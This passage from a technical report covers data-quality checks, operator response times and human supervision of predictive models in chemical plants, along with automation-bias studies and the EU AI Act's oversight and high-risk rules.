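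A scaling error can disable an ordinary alarm as well as a model. With the wrong scale in the table, the 165°C alarm would sound only when the reactor reached 206°C. The check also has to test the whole path. At Texas City, technicians tested a different high-level alarm by pushing its float up with a rod, which showed that the switch worked but could not reveal the hole in the float.

**Frozen and stale readings.** A working thermometer's reading varies slightly, so twenty minutes without any change suggests a fault. However, some software sends a new reading only after a large enough change. OPC Foundation's *Data Access specific usage of Services* defines an optional deadband as a percentage of an instrument's normal range. With a deadband of 1% on a range of 0–200°C, the server sends nothing until the temperature has moved by more than 2°C. A working sensor on a steady reactor then looks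 the same as a frozen one, and an old time stamp no longer suggests a fault. The check for frozen readings therefore has to run before the deadband is applied, and the connection needs a separate, regular signal to show that it is still working.

**Filled gaps.** OPC Foundation's *StatusCode assigned to a value* requires a server with no known value to return an empty one. What happens next depends on the software. Cognite's *Reference* describes a data platform that leaves bad readings out of its responses by default, so a program may get fifty readings where it expected sixty, with nothing to mark the gap. When OPC UA software projects a signal past its last reading, the OPC Foundation's default is to hold the last known value constant, so the temperature in the table could stay at 152°C while the reactor passed its alarm limit.

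Filling gaps in historical data can also make a model look better than it is. If the historian has readings for 14:00 and 14:10, straight-line interpolation uses both to calculate a value for 14:05. The model then trains on a value that partly depends on the 14:10 reading, which wouldn't be available at 14:05 in live use.

**Inputs outside the training range.** Checking each input against its own highest and lowest training value misses unusual combinations. Suppose feed rate and coolant flow had a correlation of 0.9 in the training data, so they nearly always rose together. Let a and b be their distances from average, measured in standard deviations (a standard measure of how much each one varies), and r the correlation. The Mahalanobis distance D measures how unusual the pair is:

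D = √[(a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)]

If feed and coolant flow are both 2 standard deviations above average, the distance D is 2.1. If feed is 2 above and coolant flow is 2 below, D is 8.9, though neither value is unusual on its own. High feed with little cooling might also be the start of a real accident, so a large D is a reason to doubt the forecast but never to assume that the reactor is fine.

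Model drift is a loss of accuracy as the plant or its data move away from those in the training set. Suppose errors in R-201's ten-minute temperature forecasts normally average zero, with a standard deviation of 2°C, and drift shifts the average to 1°C. The average of n independent errors has a standard deviation of 2/√n. The 1°C shift is three times this standard deviation when n is 36, which takes a day and a half at one independent forecast an hour. Forecasts a minute apart have mostly the same errors, so they can't be counted separately.

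A model that predicts only emergency shutdowns gives engineers much less data for checking its predictions. A plant with two emergency shutdowns a year would need 18 years to record 36. It therefore makes sense to have such a model also forecast something that engineers can check every hour, even if operators never see that forecast.

A persistent error doesn't show whether the model, the thermometer or the reactor has changed. Engineers should check the instruments before retraining, because a model retrained on a thermometer that reads 4°C low will learn to predict the low reading. Comparing several sensors helps to identify a faulty one. *Validation of critical signals for the safety parameter display system* describes software that combined readings from multiple sensors at two Millstone nuclear units. Its developers tested the software offline on recorded and simulated data. With three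 thermometers, the simplest method is to use the middle value, so that one bad instrument can't move the result far. This doesn't correct a calibration error shared by all three, because the middle value will be wrong too.

**Falsified and corrupted messages.** Error-detecting codes catch most accidental corruption, but not all of it. SCSC describes a data link between safety-critical systems on which a failed transceiver sent continuous random noise. The receivers checked every message, but the designers had planned for occasional errors, and several false messages a second passed the check. For example, if a 16-bit check passes one random message in 65,536 and 200,000 arrive each second, about three get through each second. Software should therefore treat a burst of rejected messages as a sign that the link has failed and stop relying on the few that pass.

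Digital signatures make forgery much harder, but someone who can change the transmitter's settings can still send false values with valid signatures. Where a false reading could hide a serious hazard, the plant needs a separate instrument that doesn't share the transmitter's path.

### Status in OPC UA and NE 107

Many instruments can diagnose some of their own faults. NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industries, recommends standard status signals for them in NE 107. In OPC UA, each value also has a status. Under the OPC Foundation's definitions, software may use a Good value, an Uncertain value may be unsuitable for some purposes, and software cannot use a Bad value. IEC published the current edition of the data-access part of OPC UA in December 2025.

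The device definitions in the table come from the OPC Foundation's *DeviceHealth property*, and the conversion comes from its *Condensed Status restricted to NE 107*. The last column is a suggestion, because the NE 107 recommendation covers only sensors and actuators, according to NAMUR's *NE 107 has been revised*.

| Device state | Meaning | OPC UA status | Possible equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
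| Failure | The device or its accessories have malfunctioned | Bad | The program has crashed |
| Function check | Someone is testing or configuring the device, or has entered a substitute value | Bad | Engineers are testing a new version |
| Out of specification | The device is outside its specified range, or its diagnostics have found a deviation | Uncertain | Inputs are outside the training range |
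| Maintenance required | The signal is valid but the device is nearly worn out | Good | Errors are growing but still within limits |

The coolant flow meter in the R-201 example reported an internal fault as "uncertain", which fits the out-of-specification state. The software still passes on values marked "uncertain", so the false low reading reached the model.

More detailed codes give the reason for a status. Under Uncertain, for example, the OPC Foundation has codes for a simulated value, a calibration fault, and a value that depends on several sources when too few of them are good. Some codes and time stamps are easy to misread. If a server loses contact with an instrument, it may keep supplying the last good value with a server time stamp that records when it last checked the connection, so a measurement that is hours old can have a time stamp from seconds ago. If somebody disconnects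 an input and types in a value, the status can be "Good, local override", and software that checks only for "Good" will treat the typed value as a measurement.

Even when a device checks itself, a status of Good rules out only the faults it can detect. A modern version of the Texas City transmitter, with the same wrong density setting, might well have reported Good all morning. Servers that have no status information also report Good, so the plant should record which of its servers base the status on actual checks.

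### When one input in twenty is bad

A forecast depends on many inputs, so the software needs a rule for combining their statuses. Withholding the forecast whenever any input is bad is simple, but it can often leave the operator without one. If each of twenty inputs is bad 1% of the time, independently, all twenty are good only 0.99^20 = 82% of the time, so the operator would have no forecast for nearly a fifth of the year.

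OPC UA has rules for combining statuses, but they apply to many readings of one signal over time, so they are only an analogy for a model. The WorstQuality calculation in OPC Foundation's *Aggregate details* corresponds to the strict rule. OPC Foundation's *StatusCode calculation* uses percentages instead. With the default settings, a result is Bad only if all of the data are bad and Good only if all are good, so a model with twenty inputs would get Uncertain whether one input was bad or nineteen were.

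Counting also treats every input as equally important. A better rule asks how much the bad input could change what the operator should do. To see how it works, suppose the R-201 model adds up its weighted inputs to get a number L, and converts L to a probability of overheating:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

With the bad input set to its average value, L is 1.39 and p is 80%. If the input has a positive weight w per standard deviation, and its true value could be anywhere within two standard deviations of the average, L lies between 1.39 − 2w and 1.39 + 2w. The software can then compare that range with the three grades suggested earlier, which have boundaries at 10% and 50%.

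| Bad input | Weight | Possible probability | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor temperature | 0.1 | 77–83% | The forecast, with a small note |
| Coolant flow | 1.5 | 17–99% | The range, marked as doubtful, with "read the local gauge" |
| Coolant flow and reactor temperature | 1.5 and 1.2 | 2–99.9% | "No forecast: coolant flow and temperature missing" |

The rule is to show the output with a note if the whole range falls in one grade, mark it as doubtful if the range covers two, and withhold the probability if it covers all three. One bad input in twenty can therefore justify either a note or a prominent mark, depending on which input is bad. In the coolant case, the output is still useful to the operator because even the lowest possible probability justifies sending someone to the gauge. OPC UA's code for too few good sources could carry the result to other software.

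The main difficulty is choosing the range. Two standard deviations cover normal running, but a complete loss of coolant lies far outside that. If the hazard could push an input to an extreme, the range should extend to the physical limit. For coolant flow, this would only bring the top of the displayed range closer to 100%, so the screen would look much the same. Other instruments, such as a thermometer on the coolant outlet, can narrow the range. A neural network has no single weight for each input, so the software can run the model on perhaps fifty values across the range and take the lowest and highest results. It should also check whether those combinations of inputs are close enough to the training data for the results to be meaningful.

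### Marking or withholding doubtful outputs

Some engineers would withhold far more than this rule does, because people tend to remember a number and forget the warning beside it. In the uncrewed-vehicle experiment, students accepted wrong advice even when the error was visible on the screen. A doubtful output can also seem to confirm another output that depends on the same broken instrument. At Texas City, the operator would have been much better off seeing "level above range, height unknown" than 7.9 feet.

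The argument for showing doubtful outputs is that instruments often fail because the plant is in trouble, as in a fire. If the software removes every doubtful output, operators lose the most information when they need it most. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) studied how degraded displays and digital controls affect nuclear operators, and added guidance on detecting and managing these conditions to its standards for reviewing control-room interfaces.

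These positions conflict less if the plant treats warnings and reassurances differently. At both Three Mile Island and Texas City, the misleading signal was reassuring. The software should show "no overheating forecast" only if every input that could change that message is good. It can show a warning based on doubtful data if it marks the warning as doubtful and names something to check. Reassurances need the stricter rule because a false one about R-201 could ruin the batch or, if the safety system also failed, kill someone, whereas a false warning might send a field worker to the gauge needlessly.

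This approach will produce some extra false warnings. A meter that keeps switching between good and bad could produce one every few minutes, so the software should combine them into a single notice until a technician repairs the meter. The approach doesn't work for a model that controls valves directly, because a wrong movement in either direction may cause harm. Such a model should stop acting on doubtful data and hand over to ordinary control or to the operator, with an alarm if someone has to respond.

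### Audit logs

After an accident, investigators need to know what the operator saw and why the software showed it. The log should therefore contain the full record of each output, the input values and statuses as the model received them, what appeared on the screen, and how the operator responded. Linking to the inputs in the historian isn't enough, because if someone later corrects a reading or fills a gap there, the model will give a different forecast when engineers rerun it.

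Each entry needs several time stamps because a single time stamp cannot show where a delay occurred. Suppose an instrument measured R-201's temperature at 13:58, the server received the reading at 13:59, the model issued its forecast at 14:00 and the screen displayed the forecast at 14:06. The model issued the forecast fourteen minutes before the 14:14 deadline, but the operator had only eight minutes to respond. An investigator who had only the 14:00 time stamp would probably blame the operator for the six-minute delay.

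The log should identify the model by a cryptographic hash of its files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. A version number alone can be wrong, because someone can copy a new file under an old name. The log should also record the settings, because changing a cut-off can hide warnings even if the model stays the same.

Hashes can also protect the log. If each entry includes the hash of the one before, anyone who changes an old entry has to recalculate every later hash. Keeping a copy of the latest hash outside the plant's control makes such a change detectable. Hashes can't prove that the original entry was true. They would not have detected the false record at Texas City, where a supervisor initialled the startup procedure to show that instrument checks were complete when most had not been done.

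The volume of stored scores is manageable. The plant with 2,000 signals produces 2.88 million scores a day, which at 200 bytes each take up 576 megabytes, or about 210 gigabytes a year. Storing every input as well would take more space, but engineers can store each shared reading once and refer to that fixed copy.

The law may set a minimum retention period, but the plant should also consider how rarely it performs the operation. The CSB could compare 19 startups at Texas City because the refinery had kept five years of computer data. One year of data would have covered about four. Managers had access to the same data before the explosion, but engineers and supervisors said they did not know how often the startups had departed from the procedure. A named person should review the log after every startup, beginning with the readings that went out of range.

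## What human supervision requires in practice

"Human supervision" can mean that an operator types in every valve setting, or that the operator reads a list of last night's settings at the start of a shift. A safety policy can use the same words for both. How useful either arrangement is depends on conditions that a plant can test, and having enough time to respond is often the hardest to meet. A log can show how long an operator had to respond to a forecast, but not whether anyone could have responded in that time.

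### Three arrangements and six conditions

An operator can approve each action before it happens, watch the model act and step in if necessary, or learn about the action afterwards.

| Arrangement | Example | How it becomes nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | For six months, operators at Yokkaichi typed in the valve settings they accepted | Requests come too fast to check, so the operator accepts them all |
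| Watching | The Yokkaichi model now moves the valves, and operators can switch it off | Nothing goes wrong for months and the operator stops looking |
| Report afterwards | A log entry shows that software started a standby pump | The harm happens before anyone reads the entry |

At Yokkaichi's old pace of one adjustment every 15 minutes, an operator who must approve each one makes four decisions an hour, which is practical. If a software agent proposes an action every minute, the operator must make 60. If a proper check takes two minutes, an hour of proposals takes two hours to check, and the operator will approve most proposals unread. Reporting actions afterwards suits those that are small and reversible. A report can help staff correct the model's next action but not the one already taken, so a plant shouldn't count reports as protection against the actions they describe.

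Each arrangement is more than nominal only under six conditions. The checks below, for a forecast that reactor R-201 will overheat, are illustrative.

| Condition | How the plant could check it |
|---|---|
| The operator notices | In a simulated upset with other alarms active, operators find the forecast within a minute |
| The operator understands | They can explain what will happen, when, and what the 80% refers to |
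| There is independent evidence | They can read an instrument that the model doesn't use |
| There is time | The whole response fits before the deadline |
| The operator has authority | They may cut the feed without asking a manager |
| There is a working fallback | If the feed valve sticks, they have another way to stop the feed |

Of the requirements for human supervision, plants probably neglect independent evidence most often. Operators have no such evidence if they can only reread the same faulty meter that supplies the model. Operators with formal authority to shut down the plant may also not use it if they expect a reprimand for every shutdown that turns out to be unnecessary.

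A fallback has to work under time pressure. Angela Summers, who runs a process-safety consultancy, gave BIC Magazine the example of an inlet valve that fails open. The procedure is to close it, but the valve doesn't respond. The operator then has less time left and must choose between sending someone to look at the valve and isolating the line upstream.

### The time test

Let N be the time the operator needs to notice a notification, D the time to diagnose the problem, A the time to act, and L the plant's lag before the action takes effect. If the harm will occur H minutes after the notification, the response works only if

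N + D + A + L < H

Since the time available is H − L, the test is the same as asking whether N + D + A fits within it.

In the earlier R-201 example, the operator had 14 minutes to act. Suppose instead that cooling fails completely, and at 14:00 the model forecasts that the reactor will reach 180°C in eight minutes. The operator needs one minute to notice, three to diagnose and one to cut the feed, and the temperature takes six minutes to respond:

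1 + 3 + 1 + 6 = 11 minutes

The forecast fails the test by three minutes, so an "Approve" button on it would give only the appearance of supervision. The safety instrumented system will shut the reactor down at 14:08 and the batch will be lost, whatever the operator decides. Skipping the diagnosis would bring the total down to exactly eight minutes, which still leaves no margin. The operator would also have to cut the feed based on the forecast alone, because a field worker would need four minutes to read the coolant gauge.

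A plant can fix this by getting the forecast earlier, finding a faster response or automating the action. If emergency coolant took effect in one minute instead of six, the total would be six minutes and the operator would have two minutes to spare. Kemble (2022) concludes in *Final element failure alarms* that an alarm on a failed shutdown valve serves no useful purpose if too little time remains for a realistic response.

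Two minutes is a small margin, and industries disagree about how much is enough. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017), a consultant's paper, recommends that the response take no more than half of the time the process allows. It also recommends giving operators more than five minutes to respond if they can do all the work from the control room, and more than ten if someone has to go into the plant. Under these rules, the process must allow more than 10 minutes in the first case and more than 20 in the second, so an eight-minute forecast is too short in both cases, even with the emergency coolant.

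Fuel depots have worked with shorter times. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, guidance that a British task group wrote after the Buncefield depot explosion of 2005, gives the example of a tank that fills at 1,200 cubic metres an hour. The example allows five minutes from the high-level alarm until the flow stops, during which 100 cubic metres enter the tank and the level rises by 0.2 metres. In another example, a company without automatic shutdown timed its emergency exercises and then allowed a cautious ten minutes for every tank. The ten-minute figure is more convincing because it is based on how long people took to do the task.

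Nuclear regulators are much stricter. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator, sets an expectation that safety will not depend on operators for about the first 30 minutes after the control room learns that a safety system is needed. In the notation above, the test becomes

max(N + D, 30) + A + L < H

An operator gets no credit for acting in the first 30 minutes, even if they could diagnose the fault in five. ONR explains that this figure is a design principle, not the result of an analysis of how long operators need. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an upset begins, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. There can be a case for less time at simpler facilities. ONR's example is a crane driver, who is already attending to the load and only has to stop the crane.

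Average response times can make an arrangement look safer than it is. Suppose that in drills the median time to notice, diagnose and act is five minutes, and that the natural logarithms of the times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. With eight minutes available, 17% of responses would come too late. Operators would need about nine and a half minutes to bring that below 10%. The plant should therefore compare the time available with its slow responses, because half of all responses take longer than the median.

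A model also misses some events, and the operator then has only the ordinary alarm as a warning. If the response is meant to prevent an accident, the operator should have enough time to complete it after that alarm. Otherwise, the operator can't prevent the accident when the model misses the event.

### How much credit an operator's response gets

Process-safety engineers quantify how much the operator reduces risk. In a layer of protection analysis, a team estimates how often an accident sequence begins and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails. Suppose R-201 loses cooling once in ten years, the safety instrumented system fails on one demand in 100, and the operator fails on one in ten. The reactor would then run away 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. Without the operator, it would run away once in 1,000 years. The operator's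 response therefore has a risk reduction factor of 10, which is one divided by its probability of failure.

Ten is also the usual limit on the risk reduction factor claimed for an alarm with an operator's response. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* puts this arrangement in a low-integrity class if the claimed factor is 10 or less. Above 10, the whole arrangement, including the operator, counts as a safety instrumented system. EEMUA's *Safety Related Alarm* uses the same threshold in its definition. An arrangement above the threshold has to meet at least SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61511, the main standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries.

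HSE's *Control systems* gives one failure in ten demands as typical for operator action and one in 100 as the best. Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, writing for ISA, consider a risk reduction factor of 100 possible for a well-designed safety alarm with its own display, but difficult to achieve. According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some companies gave alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others allowed a factor of up to 100.

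A plant can claim even a factor of 10 for operator response only under certain conditions. The later edition of *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, by Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group, requires a protection layer to be effective, independent and auditable. An effective layer has the means to detect the hazard, decide what to do and do it. If the accident begins with a failed tank gauge, an alarm from the same gauge gets no credit. Bridges also excludes an operator whose own mistake started the sequence, because the fatigue or misunderstanding that caused the mistake is probably still present. Fialkowski and colleagues suggest that a plant may deserve no credit if its operators average more than 12 alarms an hour, spend more than 5% of their time in alarm floods, or work with an alarm system that nobody monitors.

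Bridges wants practice and data to support the one-in-ten figure, possibly one drill per operator per alarm each year. It takes about 30 drills without a failure to support a failure rate of 10%, and 300 to support 1%, by the rule used earlier for samples of hidden warnings (three divided by the sample size). Ten operators each doing one drill a year would need three years to complete 30 drills and 30 years to complete 300. Operators who know that a drill is coming will also do better than they would with an unexpected alarm at four in the morning.

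Adding a model to this chain creates several problems, the first being that the model can also fail. If it forecasts 95% of real events in time, its software runs 98% of the time and the operator responds correctly to 90% of forecasts, the chain works 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90 = 84% of the time, assuming independent failures. This gives a risk reduction factor of about 6, so a plant that claimed a factor of 10 based on the operator's response alone would overstate the risk reduction.

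The forecast and the ordinary alarm also go to the same person. An operator who misjudges the first will probably misjudge the second, so the plant can't multiply their risk reduction factors of 10 to claim a factor of 100. Both may also depend on the same transmitter. If the model has been retrained since last year's drills, those drills tested responses to a different model. Fialkowski and colleagues expect the response to a safety alarm to fall towards zero as the share of false alarms rises towards 50%. Many forecasts of rare events would exceed that share.

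The Process Safety Leadership Group does not count software that helps operators track tank filling as a protection layer, but it does let such aids support the reliability claimed for the operator. That seems right for most forecasts too. The plant takes credit for the ordinary alarm and the operator's response to it, and uses the model to improve that response. The group also warns that operators may come to rely on the aid to decide when to act. If R-201's operators stop watching the temperature because the model usually warns them, they will respond more slowly when it doesn't, and the plant should reduce the credit it claims for them.

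### What happens to people who supervise automation

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine without checking other evidence, either by following its advice or by missing events it does not flag. In 1999 Linda Skitka and two colleagues measured both errors in a simulated flying task with 80 students. Students with a computer aid caught 59% of the events that the aid did not flag, while students without one caught 97%. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although fully reliable instruments in front of them showed that it was wrong.

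Professionals can also be misled by faulty automated advice. A randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, offered 44 physicians advice from a language model. Half were offered error-free advice, and half were offered advice with serious errors inserted by the researchers. The first group averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians had already completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of them did so.

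The trial probably overstates the harm from bad advice, because the comparison group received good advice rather than no advice, and some of the 14-point difference may be the benefit of correct answers. It is still strong evidence that training doesn't remove the problem, especially since the physicians worked on written cases, without the pressure of an overheating plant. The result will still matter as models improve, because the researchers inserted the errors deliberately, and a model that is wrong less often gives people less practice at catching its errors.

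Watching for rare events is also hard. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. Control-room operators have more varied work, including telephone calls and coordinating field workers, so their detection rate may fall less. But if an operator's only remaining task were to watch a model run the plant, the work would be closer to Mackworth's experiment.

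People can lose skills they stop using, some faster than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' hand flying was mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. In a 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centres, doctors working without AI found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

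The pilots' result is the more worrying one for a plant. Opening a valve by hand is easy, but operators would lose the ability to work out which valve to open. Early users of automation also have the advantage of having learned to run the process manually, which later users may lack. Operators at Yokkaichi had run it that way for years before the model took over, but someone who joined last year may never have had to keep the tower level steady for a whole shift.

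### Control-room studies that found no such cost

Most of this evidence comes from outside control rooms. In 2014, a meta-analysis of 18 studies found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but left people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Few of the studies used real operators in complex settings.

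Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator, using software that helped the crews carry out procedures at several degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected loss of performance after a failure did not appear. The researchers concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

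Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their main objection is that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve in the plant failed to close while the software that helped the crews kept working. They also point out that the awareness measure asked which readings were important rather than what the readings were, that each condition had only eight crews, and that the crews' own ratings did suggest they felt more detached with more automation.

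The objection about what failed is persuasive, but the result is still useful within limits. The experiment suggests that good automation does not make trained crews worse at handling a broken valve. It can't show how they would respond to a model that wrongly reported the valve as shut. *Impact of Automation*, a rail signalling experiment by Balfe et al., also found benefits. Perceived workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. A plant could therefore benefit considerably from automation in ordinary upsets and still be badly prepared for model errors.

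### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended to July 2026. Providers, who develop the systems, must design them with suitable interface tools so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. The provider can build measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out. Either way, the people in charge of oversight must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

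Operators must first be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies. They can learn the limitations in training, as the ship-navigation experiment suggested. Continuous monitoring is much less realistic, given what Mackworth found. Software that reports stale data or inputs outside the tested range would help operators monitor the system more than an instruction to stay alert would.

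The second ability is to remain aware of automation bias, and the evidence is least encouraging here. The physicians had 20 hours of training and still did worse with flawed advice. A provider could satisfy the literal wording with an on-screen warning, since the text requires awareness of the bias but not resistance to it.

Third, people must be able to interpret the output correctly. They can do this with a forecast that gives a calibrated probability, a named event and a deadline, and a plant can test it by asking operators what the panel means. This is harder with a paragraph of generated text. Correct interpretation also doesn't guarantee a good decision. In the uncrewed-vehicle experiment, students accepted wrong advice when the error was visible on the screen.

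They must also be able to disregard or override the output. The physicians were completely free to do so, but they apparently had no reason to doubt the advice when they read it, and a right to override doesn't provide one. An operator who has an independent gauge and ten minutes to read it can really override the output, but with the eight-minute forecast for R-201, the same operator can only guess.

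The fifth and last ability is to intervene, or to stop the system in a safe state. A stop button suits a robot arm better than a chemical plant, where the reaction continues after the model stops. At Yokkaichi, switching the model off returns control of two valves to people, so it is safe only if they still know how to run the tower. In a system that performs a safety function, a stop button could be dangerous. ONR expects that operators will not be able to disable a safety system that is responding correctly to a real demand. The qualification "as appropriate" probably allows for both principles, but a designer who reads only the fifth ability could easily add a stop button where there should not be one.

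### The case against nominal oversight, and the replies

Critics of human oversight rules argue that the rules can make a plant less safe. People often miss a machine's errors, so the operator provides less protection than is documented. They say managers rely on the documents and spend less on other safeguards, and that after an accident the operator takes the blame for approving something nobody could have checked. One expert told the International Association of Privacy Professionals (*EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*) that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI.

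There is good evidence that people miss errors, but much less evidence that oversight rules cause companies to neglect other safeguards. Article 14 does not encourage such neglect. It describes oversight as a way to reduce risks, particularly those that remain after the Act's other requirements have been met. Still, the criticism has a practical basis in how inspectors work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance testing can't easily address whether oversight is effective. For example, an inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button exists, but not that anyone would press it in time.

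Better displays are the most popular proposal for improving human supervision. They help operators notice and understand a model's output and can direct them to independent evidence, although some only make operators more likely to agree with the output. Better displays can't give an operator more than eight minutes to respond to an eight-minute forecast, or give a nervous operator the authority to stop production.

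A stronger reply is to measure how well people oversee the system. Plants could copy the design of *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians. Three of its six cases included deliberately wrong advice, to test whether physicians matched their scrutiny to the quality of the advice. A plant's test needs cases with good advice as well as bad, because a supervisor can also do harm by rejecting good advice.

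Let e be the share of the model's advice that is wrong, c the share of wrong advice that the supervisor catches, and r the share of right advice that the supervisor rejects. If accepting wrong advice costs M and rejecting right advice costs A, supervision is worthwhile when

e × c × M > (1 − e) × r × A

Suppose the model is wrong 2% of the time, and the supervisor catches half of the errors but rejects 3% of the good advice. The final decision is then wrong 3.9% of the time, almost twice as often as if the operator had always followed the model. Supervision is still worthwhile if accepting wrong advice does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting good advice. If the model improves until it is wrong only 0.2% of the time and the supervisor stays the same, accepting wrong advice has to do more than about 30 times as much harm. It easily does when the error could overflow a tank,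 but not when the model is trimming steam use. Requiring a person to approve every model's advice is therefore hard to justify.

The measurements have to come from a simulator, since nobody should feed false forecasts to the operator of a live reactor. Summers told BIC Magazine that until a plant tests an operator's response under realistic conditions, "that layer of protection is still an assumption." She works in process safety commercially, but the nuclear industry has followed the same principle for years. Under NRC guidance on manual actions during fires, staff should carry out the actions as far as possible in timed demonstrations. However, a small plant may not have a simulator, operators in a test expect something to go wrong, and a simulator can reproduce only the failures its designers thought of.

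Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose a way to keep people practised during ordinary work. Their untested concept is for submarine crews who review AI findings about cyberattacks. Software would estimate how busy the crew is and send fewer low-value items at busy times. It would also require the crew to review a regular sample of items that the AI could have handled alone, and save all the items it hid so that they could be audited. The required reviews would transfer well to a control room in quiet hours. Showing operators less when they are busy is riskier, as the high-flow alarm at Toledo showed.

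The most effective reply to the critics is to leave fewer decisions to people. If a hazard develops faster than anyone can respond, a fixed rule should act automatically, as ONR expects for faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes. For the eight-minute case at R-201, the plant could install an independent trip that cuts the feed when coolant flow is lost, with enough instruments that one broken meter would not ruin a batch. The operator could not prevent the shutdown, but the forecast would help them prepare for it.

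Automating the fast decisions also has drawbacks. Bridges defends human response partly because people can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown, and every restart is risky, as Texas City showed. Automation also takes away some of the practice that operators need for the slow decisions. A plant that automates the fast ones should schedule regular manual running in calm conditions, and time its operators in the simulator on the decisions they still make.

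## What a minimum standard would need to say

Few laws require a plant to time its operators in a simulator, or even to count a model's false warnings. The EU AI Act comes closest, but it applies only to some plants and its main requirements haven't taken effect yet. Most of the other documents are guidance or drafts.

### What the EU AI Act covers, and from when

The AI Act places its heaviest duties, including human oversight and logging, on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Annex I adds AI in products that European safety law already regulates, such as pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. The infrastructure entry in Annex III does not name refineries or chemical works, so most of their process models will be high-risk only if they qualify under Annex I.

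In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties because the standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready. The duties for listed uses had been due to start in August 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Act will take full effect in 2028.

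| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | The new Machinery Regulation is due to apply |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product law makes AI Act duties redundant |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for listed uses, such as water and electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for regulated products; AI requirements for machinery must apply |
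| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A vendor that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A forecasting product launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. The recital that explains this exemption doesn't mention retraining, which can change how often a system warns operators even if its design stays the same.

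Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the AI Act require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and require both the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The 2026 amendments did not change that period. Six months is short for a process plant. At Texas City, six months of logs would have covered about two of the 19 startups that investigators compared.

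### Which forecasts count as high-risk

*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, sets out three conditions that a system used in infrastructure must meet to be high-risk. The system must be intended as a safety component, it must serve one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and the organisation using it must be a "critical entity" that its government has designated under a separate directive. The same forecast could therefore be high-risk at one water company but not at a neighbouring one that has not been designated.

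The first condition is the hardest to apply. The examples below come from *Critical Infrastructure*, a page on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk.

| System | Draft classification | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | High-risk | It is a safety component |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown | High-risk | It concerns critical functions |
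| Anomaly detection on a grid, for a person to check | Not high-risk | It only enriches that person's decision |
| Warning to a grid control centre of a coming outage | Not high-risk | It is one precaution among several |
| Patrol robot that detects problems in a heating plant | Not high-risk | It cannot intervene |

These examples are hard to reconcile. Neither the pressure sensor nor the robot can intervene. The two anomaly detectors could be the same software, with manuals that differ only in the stated purpose. The reasoning for the outage warning is that a wrong warning doesn't cause an outage. That is fair, but it leaves out outages that the model fails to forecast after operators have stopped looking for themselves.

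The product route uses a broader test. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats detecting abnormal behaviour that may lead to harm as a safety function, along with detecting worn parts that need replacing. A model without a safety purpose can also be a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. The Commission gives the example of software that saves gas by improving combustion in a household appliance, which is a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. Failure includes missed events, false warnings, drift and late outputs.

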